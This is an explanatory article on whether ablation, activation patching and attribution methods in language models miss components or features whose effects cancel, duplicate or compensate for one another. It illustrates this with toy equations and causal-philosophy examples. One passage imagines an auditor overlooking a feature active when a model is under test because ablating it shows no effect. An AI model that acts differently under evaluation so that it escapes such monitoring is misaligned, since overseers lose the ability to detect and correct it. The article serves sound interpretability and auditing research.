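# Whether ablation and attribution methods detect features whose effects cancel out

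## How researchers measure what a part of a network does

Ablation and attribution are two families of methods for working out which parts of a neural network produce a given output. In ablation, a researcher disables a part and records how the output changes. In attribution, the researcher leaves the network as it is and calculates a score for each part's share of the output. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations. With either method, a part that contributes to the output can still score close to zero because another part has the opposite effect, does the same job, or compensates when the first is removed.

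Researchers need such methods because developers design a network's training process, but the training itself sets the numerical weights, often billions of them. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Interest in measuring the causal role of individual parts of language models spread after 2020, when Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues scored neurons and attention heads for their role in gender bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

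### Transformers and logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

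Much later work has adopted the description of this architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every position in the text has a running total, the residual stream. Heads and MLPs take their input from the stream and add their output back into it:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

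GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which researchers have tested many of these methods, has 144 attention heads. Gaperon, the newer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

When a head adds a vector to the residual stream, the vector stays there unless a later part cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some parts do this. They found MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so such a neuron would detect a pattern in the stream and subtract it.

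After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, every logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition in full. However, just before the unembedding, the network rescales the whole stream by a factor that depends on everything in it, so the split into separate terms is exact only if that factor stays fixed.

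Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually track a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. For the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave some milk to", the difference is logit(Mary) − logit(John). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure more than the alternatives, partly because each part's contribution adds to it. The measure is designed to give a score of zero to a part that raises the logits of both names equally.

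### Components and features

A component is any part of the network on which a researcher can intervene, from a single neuron to a whole layer. Neurons are easy to list and test one by one, but *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that they often do not correspond to properties people can recognise. A single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things.

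For this reason much recent work looks for features instead. Nobody has produced an agreed definition. The usual working one is a direction in the network's activations (an activation being the value that a part takes on a given input) that stands for some property of the input, for instance that the text is in French. The most popular tools for finding such directions include the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. It rebuilds each activation vector h as a weighted sum of learned directions:

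h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activation vector h as a weighted sum of directions. Each direction d is a feature, and its weight f is how active the feature is. There can be many more directions than entries in h, but training pushes nearly all the weights to zero on any one input. Researchers ablate a feature by setting its f to zero and leaving the other terms unchanged. Even without ablation, the reconstruction loses some of the information in h. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, and the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

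### Ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the network, overwrites the component's activation with an uninformative value, and lets everything after it recompute. The score is the gap in performance between the altered run and the ordinary one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put the common versions into one notation, in which A(x) is the component's value on input x:

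- Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces A(x) with the average of A over a dataset.
- Resample ablation replaces A(x) with A(x′), where x′ is another input from the dataset, picked at random.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it has no special meaning inside the network, and a component may never output it in normal operation. Mean ablation keeps the part of the component's output that is the same on every input and removes only the part that varies. Resampling inserts a value that the network does produce, but the results are noisy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) took replacement values from 15 other prompts because single replacements gave such different results. The three methods can give different results for the same component.

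### Activation patching

Ablation removes everything that a component carries. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", a component may carry both the language of the sentence and the identity of the landmark, and one cannot tell from a drop in performance which mattered. Activation patching narrows the question with a second prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the clean prompt is the one about the Colosseum and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". Only the landmark differs, so a change in the output points to parts that deal with the landmark, rather than with something the prompts share, such as their language.

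The researcher runs the model on both prompts, stores the activations, and then runs it again with one component's activation swapped. In noising, this last run uses the clean prompt, but the component takes its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" shrinks, the clean value was necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, the last run uses the corrupted prompt, but the component takes its clean value. If the preference for "Rome" returns, the clean value was sufficient to restore it.

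Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result of denoising as a share of the gap between the two ordinary runs, where LD is the logit difference:

share restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and −2 after the patch, patching the component has restored 2/8, or a quarter, of the behaviour.

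Noising is now the default way to measure importance, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). The choice between noising and denoising matters because the rest of the network is in a different state in each case. Heimersheim and Nanda use small logical circuits to show that a component can have no effect under noising and a clear effect under denoising, or the reverse.

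### Total, direct and indirect effects

When a researcher changes a component, the output can change by two routes. The component's own vector in the residual stream is different, and later heads and MLPs, which take their input from the stream, may respond. McGrath and colleagues separate these routes with definitions from the study of causation. Let Y be the output measure, such as the logit difference. Let z be the component's ordinary value and z′ its replacement. Let m(z) stand for the values that all later parts take when the component has the value z, and m(z′) for the values they take after the replacement. Then:

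total effect = Y(z′, m(z′)) − Y(z, m(z))

direct effect = Y(z′, m(z)) − Y(z, m(z))

indirect effect = Y(z, m(z′)) − Y(z, m(z))

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and its output causes a later MLP to add 1 more. Zero ablation of the head removes both contributions, so the total effect is −3, the sum of a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of −1. In a transformer, direct and indirect effects on logits add up to the total effect as long as the final rescaling stays fixed.

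Ordinary ablation and patching let all later parts recompute, so they measure the total effect. To measure a head's direct effect, a researcher can run the network unchanged, then subtract the head's output from the final residual stream and add the ablated output. *Successor Heads* (2023) uses this procedure. Direct logit attribution takes less computation. It multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to calculate what the component adds to each logit. McGrath and colleagues show that, with the rescaling factor fixed, this equals the direct effect of zero ablation, up to sign.

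Terminology varies between papers. Vig and colleagues took their terms from causal mediation analysis, where the cause is a change in the input and the component is a mediator, something that lies between input and output. They use "indirect effect" to mean the portion of the input's effect that travels through the component, whether it then goes straight to the output or passes through later parts first. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the term the same way. The indirect effect they compute by noising is, apart from the sign, what McGrath and colleagues would call the component's total effect.

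### Attribution patching

Patching is slow because each component needs its own forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but it becomes a burden for the connections between all pairs of components and is impractical for millions of sparse autoencoder features in a large model.

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give the formula for an activation e and an output measure L:

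change in L ≈ (e corrupted − e clean) · ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes when e moves slightly from its clean value and everything after it is recomputed. Multiplying this rate by the change in e that patching would cause gives a first-order estimate of the total effect. If e is a single number that would fall from 2.0 to 0.5, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6.

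The method needs few passes because software can compute all the gradients in one backward pass, which works from the output back towards the input. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the values of e for every part of the network. Three passes therefore score every part, however many there are. The estimate is exact if L changes linearly with e between the two values, and can be far off if it does not.

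### What the scores decide

Researchers use the scores mostly to decide where to look. Heimersheim and Nanda describe exploratory work as a sweep, in which researchers patch components one at a time, across layers and positions, to get an idea of which ones take part in a task. Researchers often then assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's parts proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. The best-known circuit, for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

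Its discoverers did much of the selection by hand, whereas automated methods follow a rule. Syed and colleagues score every edge (a connection from one component to a later one), rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores, and keep the top k. This discards edges with scores near zero without anyone examining them.

Researchers rely on this filter even more when they study features, because nobody can read through millions of them. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour as one of the field's aims. For example, an auditor might find a feature that is active when a model is under test, and want to know whether it affects the model's answers. If ablating the feature changes nothing, the auditor will probably decide that it has no effect and move on. Researchers lose some hours on a component with an inflated score before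 closer study exposes the mistake, but they may never look closely at one with a false zero.

McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model one at a time. They advise against concluding that a component has no influence just because removing it leaves the output unchanged. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) counts ablation as a standard tool but gives the same caution, because later components adjust when an earlier one is missing. Ferrando and colleagues do draw this conclusion for the tokens of a prompt: if removing a token leaves the prediction as it was, "we conclude that the i-th token has no influence".

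## Five small cases of cancellation, redundancy and compensation

Five small cases show how cancellation, redundancy and compensation can each hide a part's effect, and how the three differ. In each case, y is the output measure, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and 10 is what the rest of the network adds to y. The letters u, v and w are the activations of individual parts, which may be components or features. Removing a part always means zero ablation, so the changes in y are total effects.

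### Cancelling pairs and cancelling paths

Case A is a cancelling pair, two separate parts that push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts:

y = 10 + u − v, where u = v = 3

The output is 10 with u and v present, 7 without u, 13 without v, and 10 without either. Removing the parts one at a time therefore reveals both effects, but a researcher who only removes them together sees no change and may conclude that neither matters.

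Joint removal is a common test. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirming a proposed circuit by patching every component outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. A circuit that leaves out both u and v would pass, because y stays at 10 when both are removed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's weights into parts and sets a stricter condition. The parts not needed for an input must be removable in any combination, not just all together.

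Leaving out only v causes a different problem, because the circuit then gives 13, more than the full network's 10. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved difficulty with negative components, parts that consistently lower performance on the task. A researcher can find half the helpful components, miss all the negative ones, and seem to have recovered the whole behaviour or more.

Case B has cancelling paths. One part reaches the output by two routes, and the routes have opposite effects:

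y = 10 + u + w, where w = −u and u = 3

Here w is a later part that takes u as its input and writes the negative of it, so w is −3 and the output is 10. If a researcher removes u, w goes to zero and the output stays at 10. Removing w alone gives 13, and removing both gives 10. Removing one part at a time therefore detects w but misses u. To detect u, the researcher has to remove it while holding w at its ordinary value of −3, which gives 7. The direct effect of removing u is −3, the indirect effect is +3, and the total effect is zero.

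In both case A and case B, one part adds 3 to the output on the ordinary run and the other subtracts 3, so direct logit attribution would give the same pair of scores. But v in case A would still be 3 if u were absent, whereas w in case B depends on u.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example from the philosophy of causation with nearly the same structure as case B. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. In case B, y depends on w and w depends on u, but y does not depend on u. Checking each link of a chain separately is therefore not enough to work out how an early part affects the output.

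Researchers also cannot tell from ordinary patching whether a part acts on the output only through a later part, or acts directly while the later part boosts or cancels its signal. To distinguish these cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which changes a part's value along one chosen connection and leaves its other connections unchanged.

### Redundant pairs and standby parts

In case C, two parts are active and each is enough to produce the whole effect:

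y = 10 + min(u + v, 3), where u = v = 3

The function min takes the smaller of its two arguments, so the pair can add at most 3. With both parts present, the output is 13. Removing either one leaves the output at 13, because the other still reaches the limit. Only removing both lowers it to 10.

Common network components can compute a limit of this kind. For any sum s, min(s, 3) equals 3 − max(0, 3 − s), and max(0, ·) is the ReLU, a function many networks apply in each neuron. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses almost the same example, a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero.

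Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They distinguish it from an AND gate, in which every input is necessary, and from an adder, in which the inputs sum. Case A is an adder with one negative input. An AND-gate version of case C would be y = 10 + min(u, v), where removing either part lowers the output from 13 to 10.

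Chen and colleagues prove that noising and denoising both recover complete adders, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. Case C illustrates the difference for an OR gate. Noising either part alone leaves the output at 13. Denoising starts with both parts at zero, where the output is 10, and restoring either one raises it to 13.

Automated searches that remove parts one after another recover only some of an OR gate. If the search removes u first, the output does not change, so u stays out. Removing v as well lowers the output to 10, so v goes back in. If the search had started with v, the resulting circuit would have contained u instead, so neither order reveals that there were two parts.

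Case D has a standby part, which is inactive until the first part is missing:

y = 10 + u + v, where v = 3 − u and u = 3

On the ordinary run, v is 0 and the output is 13. Removing u raises v to 3, so the output is still 13. Removing v changes nothing because v is already 0. Removing both lowers the output to 10.

Mueller illustrates the difference between cases C and D with two people throwing rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit the bottle at once and either alone would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined, as in case C. If one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle a moment later, the first has preempted the second, as in case D. Mueller counts the backup behaviour that researchers have found in language models as preemption.

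Removing u, v or both gives the same outputs in case D as in case C, so these tests cannot distinguish redundancy from compensation. A researcher can distinguish them by removing u while holding v at its ordinary value. The output then stays at 13 in case C, where that value is 3, but falls to 10 in case D, where it is 0. Recording v before and after removing u also works, since v stays at 3 in case C and rises from 0 to 3 in case D.

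Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. The comparison works for removals but can fail for denoising. If a corrupted prompt lowers u to zero and v is free to respond, the corrupted run already outputs 13, so the researcher has no lost behaviour to restore. In case D, a researcher who removes parts sequentially, starting with u, will discard u and keep v, and so explain the output by a part that added nothing to it on the ordinary run.

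### Cancellation across inputs

In cases A to D the effects offset each other within a single run. In case E they do so only across a dataset:

y = 10 + su, where u = 3, with s = +1 on half the inputs and s = −1 on the rest

The factor s stands for another property of the input, which determines whether u raises or lowers the output. The output is 13 on half the inputs and 7 on the other half. Removing u makes it 10 on every input, so each output changes by −3 or +3, but the average change is zero.

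Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a cancellation ratio that measures how far this has gone:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of the |effects|

The ratio is 1 in case E, where the effects cancel completely. If s were +1 on three quarters of the inputs, the average effect would be −1.5, the average size of the effect would still be 3, and the ratio would be 0.5. Kramár and colleagues report that effects often cancel across a set of prompts, so they drop the sign of each estimate before averaging. In case E, this would give u a score of 3.

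### The cases side by side

The table below also includes a simple attribution score, gradient times activation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this score is implicitly relative to a baseline of zero for the part's value. Apart from the sign, it is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, so a score of +3 is a prediction that removing the part will lower the output by 3.

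| Case | Ordinary output | Without u | Without the other part | Without both | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cancelling pair | 10 | 7 | 13 | 10 | u: +3, v: −3 |
| B, cancelling paths | 10 | 10 | 13 | 10 | u: 0, w: −3 |
| C, redundant pair | 13 | 13 | 13 | 10 | u: 0, v: 0 |
| D, standby part | 13 | 13 | 13 | 10 | u: 0, v: 0 |
| E, cancellation across inputs | 13 or 7 | 10 | – | – | u: +3 or −3, by input |

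Single removal finds both members of a cancelling pair, but joint removal misses them. With a redundant pair or a standby part, single removal finds neither part, but joint removal shows that the two together matter. With cancelling paths, single removal finds only w, and joint removal misses both parts. A researcher who removes u alone, the other part alone and then both will see some change in every case, but in case B none of these changes shows that u matters.

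Gradient times activation agrees with single removal in every row, but the zeros have different causes. In case B, u has a slope of +1 through its own route and −1 through w, which add up to zero. In case C, u + v is 6, far enough above the limit of 3 that a small change in either part makes no difference. In case D, u has a slope of zero for the same reason as in case B, while v has a slope of 1 but an activation of zero. In these cases, the attribution score gives the same results as single removal with less compute, but it also misses the same features.

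The table also helps define the three terms. Two contributions cancel when both are present on the ordinary run and have opposite signs. They are redundant when, on the ordinary run, they point the same way and either would be enough. Compensation is a response to a change, so one can observe it only by intervening and recording what later parts do. One part can cancel and compensate at once under these definitions. In case B, w cancels u on the ordinary run, and when u disappears, w rises from −3 to 0, which makes up for the loss.

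### Cancelling and compensating as one mechanism

A single formula covers cases B and D. Let r be the later part and c a constant:

y = 10 + u + r, where r = c − u

Setting c to 0 gives case B, and setting it to 3 gives case D. For any value of c, r falls by 1 whenever u rises by 1, so the slope from u to y is zero. When u goes from 3 to 0, r rises by 3. The constant only sets the value of r on the ordinary run, which is −3 in case B and 0 in case D. Setting c to 1 combines the two cases. The later part then subtracts 2 from the output when u is 3 and adds 1 when u is 0, so the output is 11 both times.

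McGrath and colleagues built a similar pair of toy models to explain why removing a layer can have so little effect. In their erasure model, the later part outputs the negative of the earlier one, as in case B. In their self-repair model, the later part outputs nothing while the earlier part has its ordinary value, and supplies a full replacement as soon as that value changes. This response is all-or-nothing, whereas the response of v in case D is graded.

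A researcher can distinguish a gradual response from a switch by removing only part of u. Lowering u from 3 to 1.5 makes a gradual v rise to 1.5, so the output stays at 13, whereas a switch would add the full 3 and bring the output to 14.5. Removing u completely does not distinguish them, because v rises to 3 and the output stays at 13 in both cases.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports a graded test of this kind. The experiments used four language models that had to judge statements true or false, and changed the signal in one or two important neurons by steps. The contribution of a typical later part followed a straight line:

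contribution = own + γ × dose

The dose is the strength of the signal that remains in the earlier neurons, γ is a fixed slope, and "own" is what the later part contributes when that signal is absent. In the formula for cases B and D, u is the dose, γ is −1, and "own" is c. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. The paper concludes that the compensating parts did not switch on after an ablation, because they were already opposing the signal before it. This is good evidence against a switch in the tested parts, but it comes from one task, and the linear fit held only within the range of values that the models naturally produce.

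Two parts can have the same slope and still work differently. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of attention head in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. Both respond to earlier heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the earlier heads predict "Mary", negative heads, which lower the name's logit, attend to it more, and backup heads, which raise its logit, attend to it less. Ablating the earlier heads makes the negative heads lower the logit less and the backup heads raise it more, so both make up for some of the loss.

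The negative heads correspond to w in case B and the backup heads to v in case D. McDougall and colleagues still consider their mechanisms qualitatively different, partly because the two kinds of head seem to rely on different information in the earlier heads' output. Cancelling and compensating can be the same mechanism, but a shared slope does not prove that they are.

### Partial versions

The zeros in these cases depend on numbers that match exactly. In a trained network two effects will rarely be exactly equal, so real cancellation is usually partial. Case B becomes partial if w offsets only four fifths of u:

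y = 10 + u + w, where w = −0.8u and u = 3

Now w is −2.4 and the output is 10.6. Removing u gives 10, a change of −0.6. Removing w gives 13, a change of +2.4, and removing both gives 10. If a researcher removes u and holds w at −2.4, the output is 7.6, so the direct effect of u is −3, five times its total effect of −0.6.

Kramár and colleagues use the ratio of direct to total effect as a sign of cancellation. They found ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 for two of the parts that attribution patching had ranked far too low, so a ratio of 5 is not extreme for a toy example.

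Case C would show partial redundancy if its limit were 4 instead of 3. The output would then be 14. Removing either part would lower it to 13, and removing both would lower it to 10, so the two single removals would account for 2 of the total drop of 4. Mueller expects partial redundancy to be the more common situation in neural networks. When several parts cause the same effect, each generally adds something measurable, so a researcher can discover each one separately.

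A standby part may also replace only some of what is missing. If v = 0.7(3 − u), removing u raises v to 2.1 and the output falls from 13 to 12.1. Heimersheim and Nanda take the 0.7 from McGrath and colleagues' measurements and argue that the remaining 0.3 of an effect is usually large enough to notice. Removing one part at a time therefore detects u but not v, since removing v still changes nothing. Mueller likewise describes preemption as a case in which ablation finds the first cause and misses the backup. When compensation is complete, as in case D, ablation misses both.

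Whether a researcher notices a partial effect depends on what they compare it with. In the partial version of case B, a cut-off of 1 would exclude u and keep w. A ranking by total effect would place u below any unrelated part that changes the output by 0.7, even though u directly adds 3 to the output.

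## Whether a feature with no net effect contributes

A researcher who removes u, sees no change and leaves it out of the explanation is relying on a short argument:

1. If a part contributes to an output, removing it changes the output.
2. Removing this part did not change the output.
3. So this part does not contribute to the output.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 2 reports a measurement, while premise 1 is a general claim about causes. Mueller traces this claim to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that, for a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* refers to more than a dozen theories of this kind and criticises the simplest, which equates causation with counterfactual dependence between distinct events. Premise 1 needs only the half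 of that theory that makes dependence necessary for causation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the weaker idea that if C causes E, manipulating C "in the right way" should change E. An ablation is only one manipulation, so a feature can meet this weaker condition even if ablating it changes nothing.

### Testing the first premise

In case C, where u and v are each enough for the whole effect, the argument implies that u does not contribute and, by the same reasoning, that v does not either. Yet removing both lowers the output by 3. One possible response is that only the pair contributes. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination and disagree about them. According to Hitchcock (2007), many authors regard them as counterexamples to the claim that an effect must depend on each of its causes, but David Lewis, who developed the modern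 counterfactual theory of causation, did not.

Treating the pair as a unit is awkward when its members respond to different things. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions the first two look interchangeable, and removing either changes little. A researcher who concludes from this that neither matters misses two different features, though a wider range of prompts would probably have distinguished them.

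Case D is a clearer counterexample. On the ordinary run, u supplies the whole 3 and the standby part v supplies nothing. Removing u makes no difference only because the removal activates v. The null result correctly describes how the network would behave without u, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that u contributed nothing on the ordinary run. Removing v also makes no difference, and in that case the same conclusion is correct because v was supplying nothing.

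As Mueller explains, Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences leads from the first to the second, even if the second does not depend directly on the first. This makes u a cause of the output in case B, because y depends on w and w depends on u. But it also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival, which sounds wrong. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) describes a case where intuition is less clear. Captain shouts "fire!", Assistant shoots, and Victim, who has overheard the order, ducks and survives. Hitchcock asked numerous colleagues whether the order caused Victim's survival. Many had no clear view, and the rest were equally divided.

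One proposal is to check each route separately. A route is active if the effect still depends on the cause when everything off the route keeps its actual value. Hitchcock (2001) argues that no active route connects cause and effect in the apparent counterexamples to the transitivity of causation. In the boulder case, the direct route from boulder to survival is inactive because, once the hiker has ducked, he lives whether or not the boulder rolls. In case B, by contrast, removing u lowers the output if w keeps its value, so the direct route from u is active. On this test, u is therefore a cause of the output even though its total effect is zero.

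Mueller expects dependence not to carry along chains in most neural networks, so the last part of a chain may not depend on the first even if each part depends on the one before it. Dependence is more secure when the middle part lies on every path from the first part to the last, which helps to guarantee that it carries through. A single neuron, attention head or sparse autoencoder feature rarely does, because the signal can go around it. The whole residual stream does, but it is too coarse to interpret. Researchers who keep only the parts that change the final output may therefore leave out the parts that explain how an intermediate feature arises.

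Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had mapped the circuit the model uses to continue a numbered list. Their map included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but showed no inputs to it. Mueller reran the same method but measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the predicted token. The new map contained features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers in any order, then for increasing sequences. It also contained features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test data more than the general mechanism. This single example, with labels that Mueller assigned by hand, shows that the choice of output measure can hide a whole chain of causes, but not that the missing features had effects that cancelled.

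Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts that a part may play a role even when intervening on it changes nothing, but does not think this threatens the use of interventions. Researchers can run a language model on the same input repeatedly, altering a different part each time, whereas nobody can rewind time to prevent first the grease fire and then the lightning strike that together burned down a house. Yetman adds that finding a behaviour to be overdetermined is itself an explanation of it.

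The reply is right about what researchers can do, but altering one part at a time is not enough. In case C, this gives two null results, the same as if neither part did anything, so the researcher has to remove both at once. The attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets. Mueller considers testing all combinations impossible and suggests compromises, such as searches that build up a set one part at a time and experiments that inject a high activation into a normally inactive part.

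With the adapted interventions, premise 1 becomes the claim that a contributing part makes a difference under some intervention, which is much easier to defend. Premise 2 then becomes the claim that the part makes no difference under any relevant intervention, which one ablation cannot show. Some researchers may accept missing a few parts in exchange for a quick search. Mueller objects that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missed parts would not be a random sample.

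### Net effects and effects along a path

Philosophers have discussed cancelling paths since 1976, when Germund Hesslow published an example about the contraceptive pill. The pill can cause thrombosis (blood clots) through a chemical it produces in the blood, but it also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. Hesslow used the example against Patrick Suppes's theory that causes raise the probability of their effects. If the pill prevents more clots than it produces, it lowers the probability of thrombosis, so the theory seems to imply that the pill does not cause thrombosis. Deborah Rosen's *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1978) defended Suppes, and the example has been a standard test for theories of causation ever since.

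For effects that simply add up, Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects* (2019), gives the formula:

total effect = c + ab

Here c is the direct effect of the cause on the outcome, a is the effect of the cause on the intermediate variable, and b is the effect of that variable on the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blood chemical adds 3 cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women, that a pregnancy adds 6 per 10,000, and that the pill lowers the probability of pregnancy by 0.5. The pill's total effect on thrombosis is then 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. Case B has the same form, with c = 1, a = −1 and b = 1.

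In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock argues that the question of whether the pill causes thrombosis is ambiguous. The pill has a net effect on thrombosis and a component effect along each path, much as an object can have one net force and several component forces acting on it. Hitchcock (2001), in *A Tale of Two Effects*, treats these as two concepts of causation. Someone who knows the net effect and all the component effects has nothing more to discover about whether the pill "really" causes thrombosis. Similarly, u in case B has no net effect on the output but has an effect of +3 along its direct path. A researcher who reports only that u "does not contribute" has not specified which kind of effect they mean.

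The net effect is the right quantity for predicting what will happen if someone changes the cause and leaves the rest of the system alone. Hitchcock imagines a woman, Carla, who is likely to become pregnant and refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. Her reasoning is faulty because, in Hitchcock's version of the example, her risk of thrombosis is higher without the pill. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, makes a similar point about a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. Deciding whether the drug benefits the population under its present habits requires the total effect, including the effect of the aspirin. Similarly, if an engineer hopes to change a model's answer by deleting u, the zero effect measured by ablation is a correct prediction that the deletion will not work.

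Effects along individual paths are more useful for explanation than net effects. If a company is asked for a safer pill, Hitchcock writes, it would be sophistry to reply that the existing one already prevents thrombosis. The pill still causes thrombosis along one path, and the company may be able to remove that path while keeping the contraceptive effect. Manufacturers have since largely done so. Pearl also discusses discrimination in hiring, where a court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of another sex and everything else had been the same. An employer might demand more of women but receive stronger applications from them, and so hire men and women at equal rates. This employer would be discriminating even though sex had no net effect on hiring.

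Path effects also help predict what happens when conditions change. Pearl prefers the direct effect of the pill for scientific explanation because it is a stable biological relationship, whereas the total effect varies with a woman's chances of becoming pregnant. With the invented numbers above, a woman who cannot become pregnant gets no benefit from the second path, so the pill raises her risk by 3 in 10,000. In case B, suppose further training weakens the later part, so that w = −0.2u. The output rises from 10 to 12.4, and removing u now lowers it by 2.4. Someone who knew only that u had no net effect would have no reason to expect this change.

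Such forecasts depend on the direct path staying the same. That is a reasonable assumption about the chemistry of a pill, but a riskier one about a network that is trained further, because training can change all the weights at once. The assumption is safer when only the input changes, because the weights stay fixed, though a part's effect along a path can still vary between inputs.

The effect along one path may also depend on the state of the other. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has a direct effect if aspirin is held at a normal dose, but none if it is held at zero, its untreated level. Weinberger criticises Hitchcock for giving no guidance on which value to choose, and for not explaining how net and component effects are related. Weinberger instead defines each path's effect relative to a particular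 change in the cause, with the other path behaving as if that change had not happened. When the paths interact, however, adding up these effects can count the same contribution twice. Anyone reporting a network component's direct effect therefore needs to state what the later parts of the network were doing during the measurement.

Mueller draws a similar distinction for neural networks. Researchers who want to edit or prune a model may need only the parts that change its output, while those who want to know how it will generalise should also keep some parts whose effects are local.

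### Whether exact cancellation is too improbable to matter

A defender of ablation can grant all of this and reply that cancelling paths hardly ever occur. Causal discovery, the branch of statistics that infers causes from correlations, has a precise version of this reply. Its standard methods assume faithfulness, which means that any statistical independence between two quantities results from the structure of the causal graph, not from a coincidence in the strengths of the effects. (Interpretability researchers use the same word differently, for how well a circuit reflects the full network.) If the pill's two paths cancelled exactly, they would violate this assumption, because the pill and thrombosis would be uncorrelated despite being causally connected. Even Papineau, who replaces the other main assumption of these methods, keeps faithfulness.

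Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines defended the assumption in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993) with what is now called the measure-zero argument. In the formula above, the paths cancel only if c = −ab. The combinations of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. If the three numbers follow a smooth distribution, the probability that they fall exactly on the surface is zero. The mathematics is sound, so objections have to concern its relevance.

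One objection is that an effect need not be exactly zero to go unnoticed. If a, b and c are each drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the total effect c + ab is never exactly zero, but it is smaller than 0.1 in magnitude in about 10% of draws. Many of those draws have two weak paths and hide nothing of interest. In about 3% of all draws, however, the direct effect c is at least 0.3 in magnitude and the total effect is still below 0.1, which would be a considerable number of cases among thousands of features.

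With finite data, a statistician cannot distinguish a very weak correlation from none, so the methods need a stronger assumption that correlations between connected quantities stay above some threshold. In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (2013), Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues showed that the combinations that violate this stronger assumption have nonzero volume, which can be surprisingly large. This volume tends to grow with the number of variables and connections between them.

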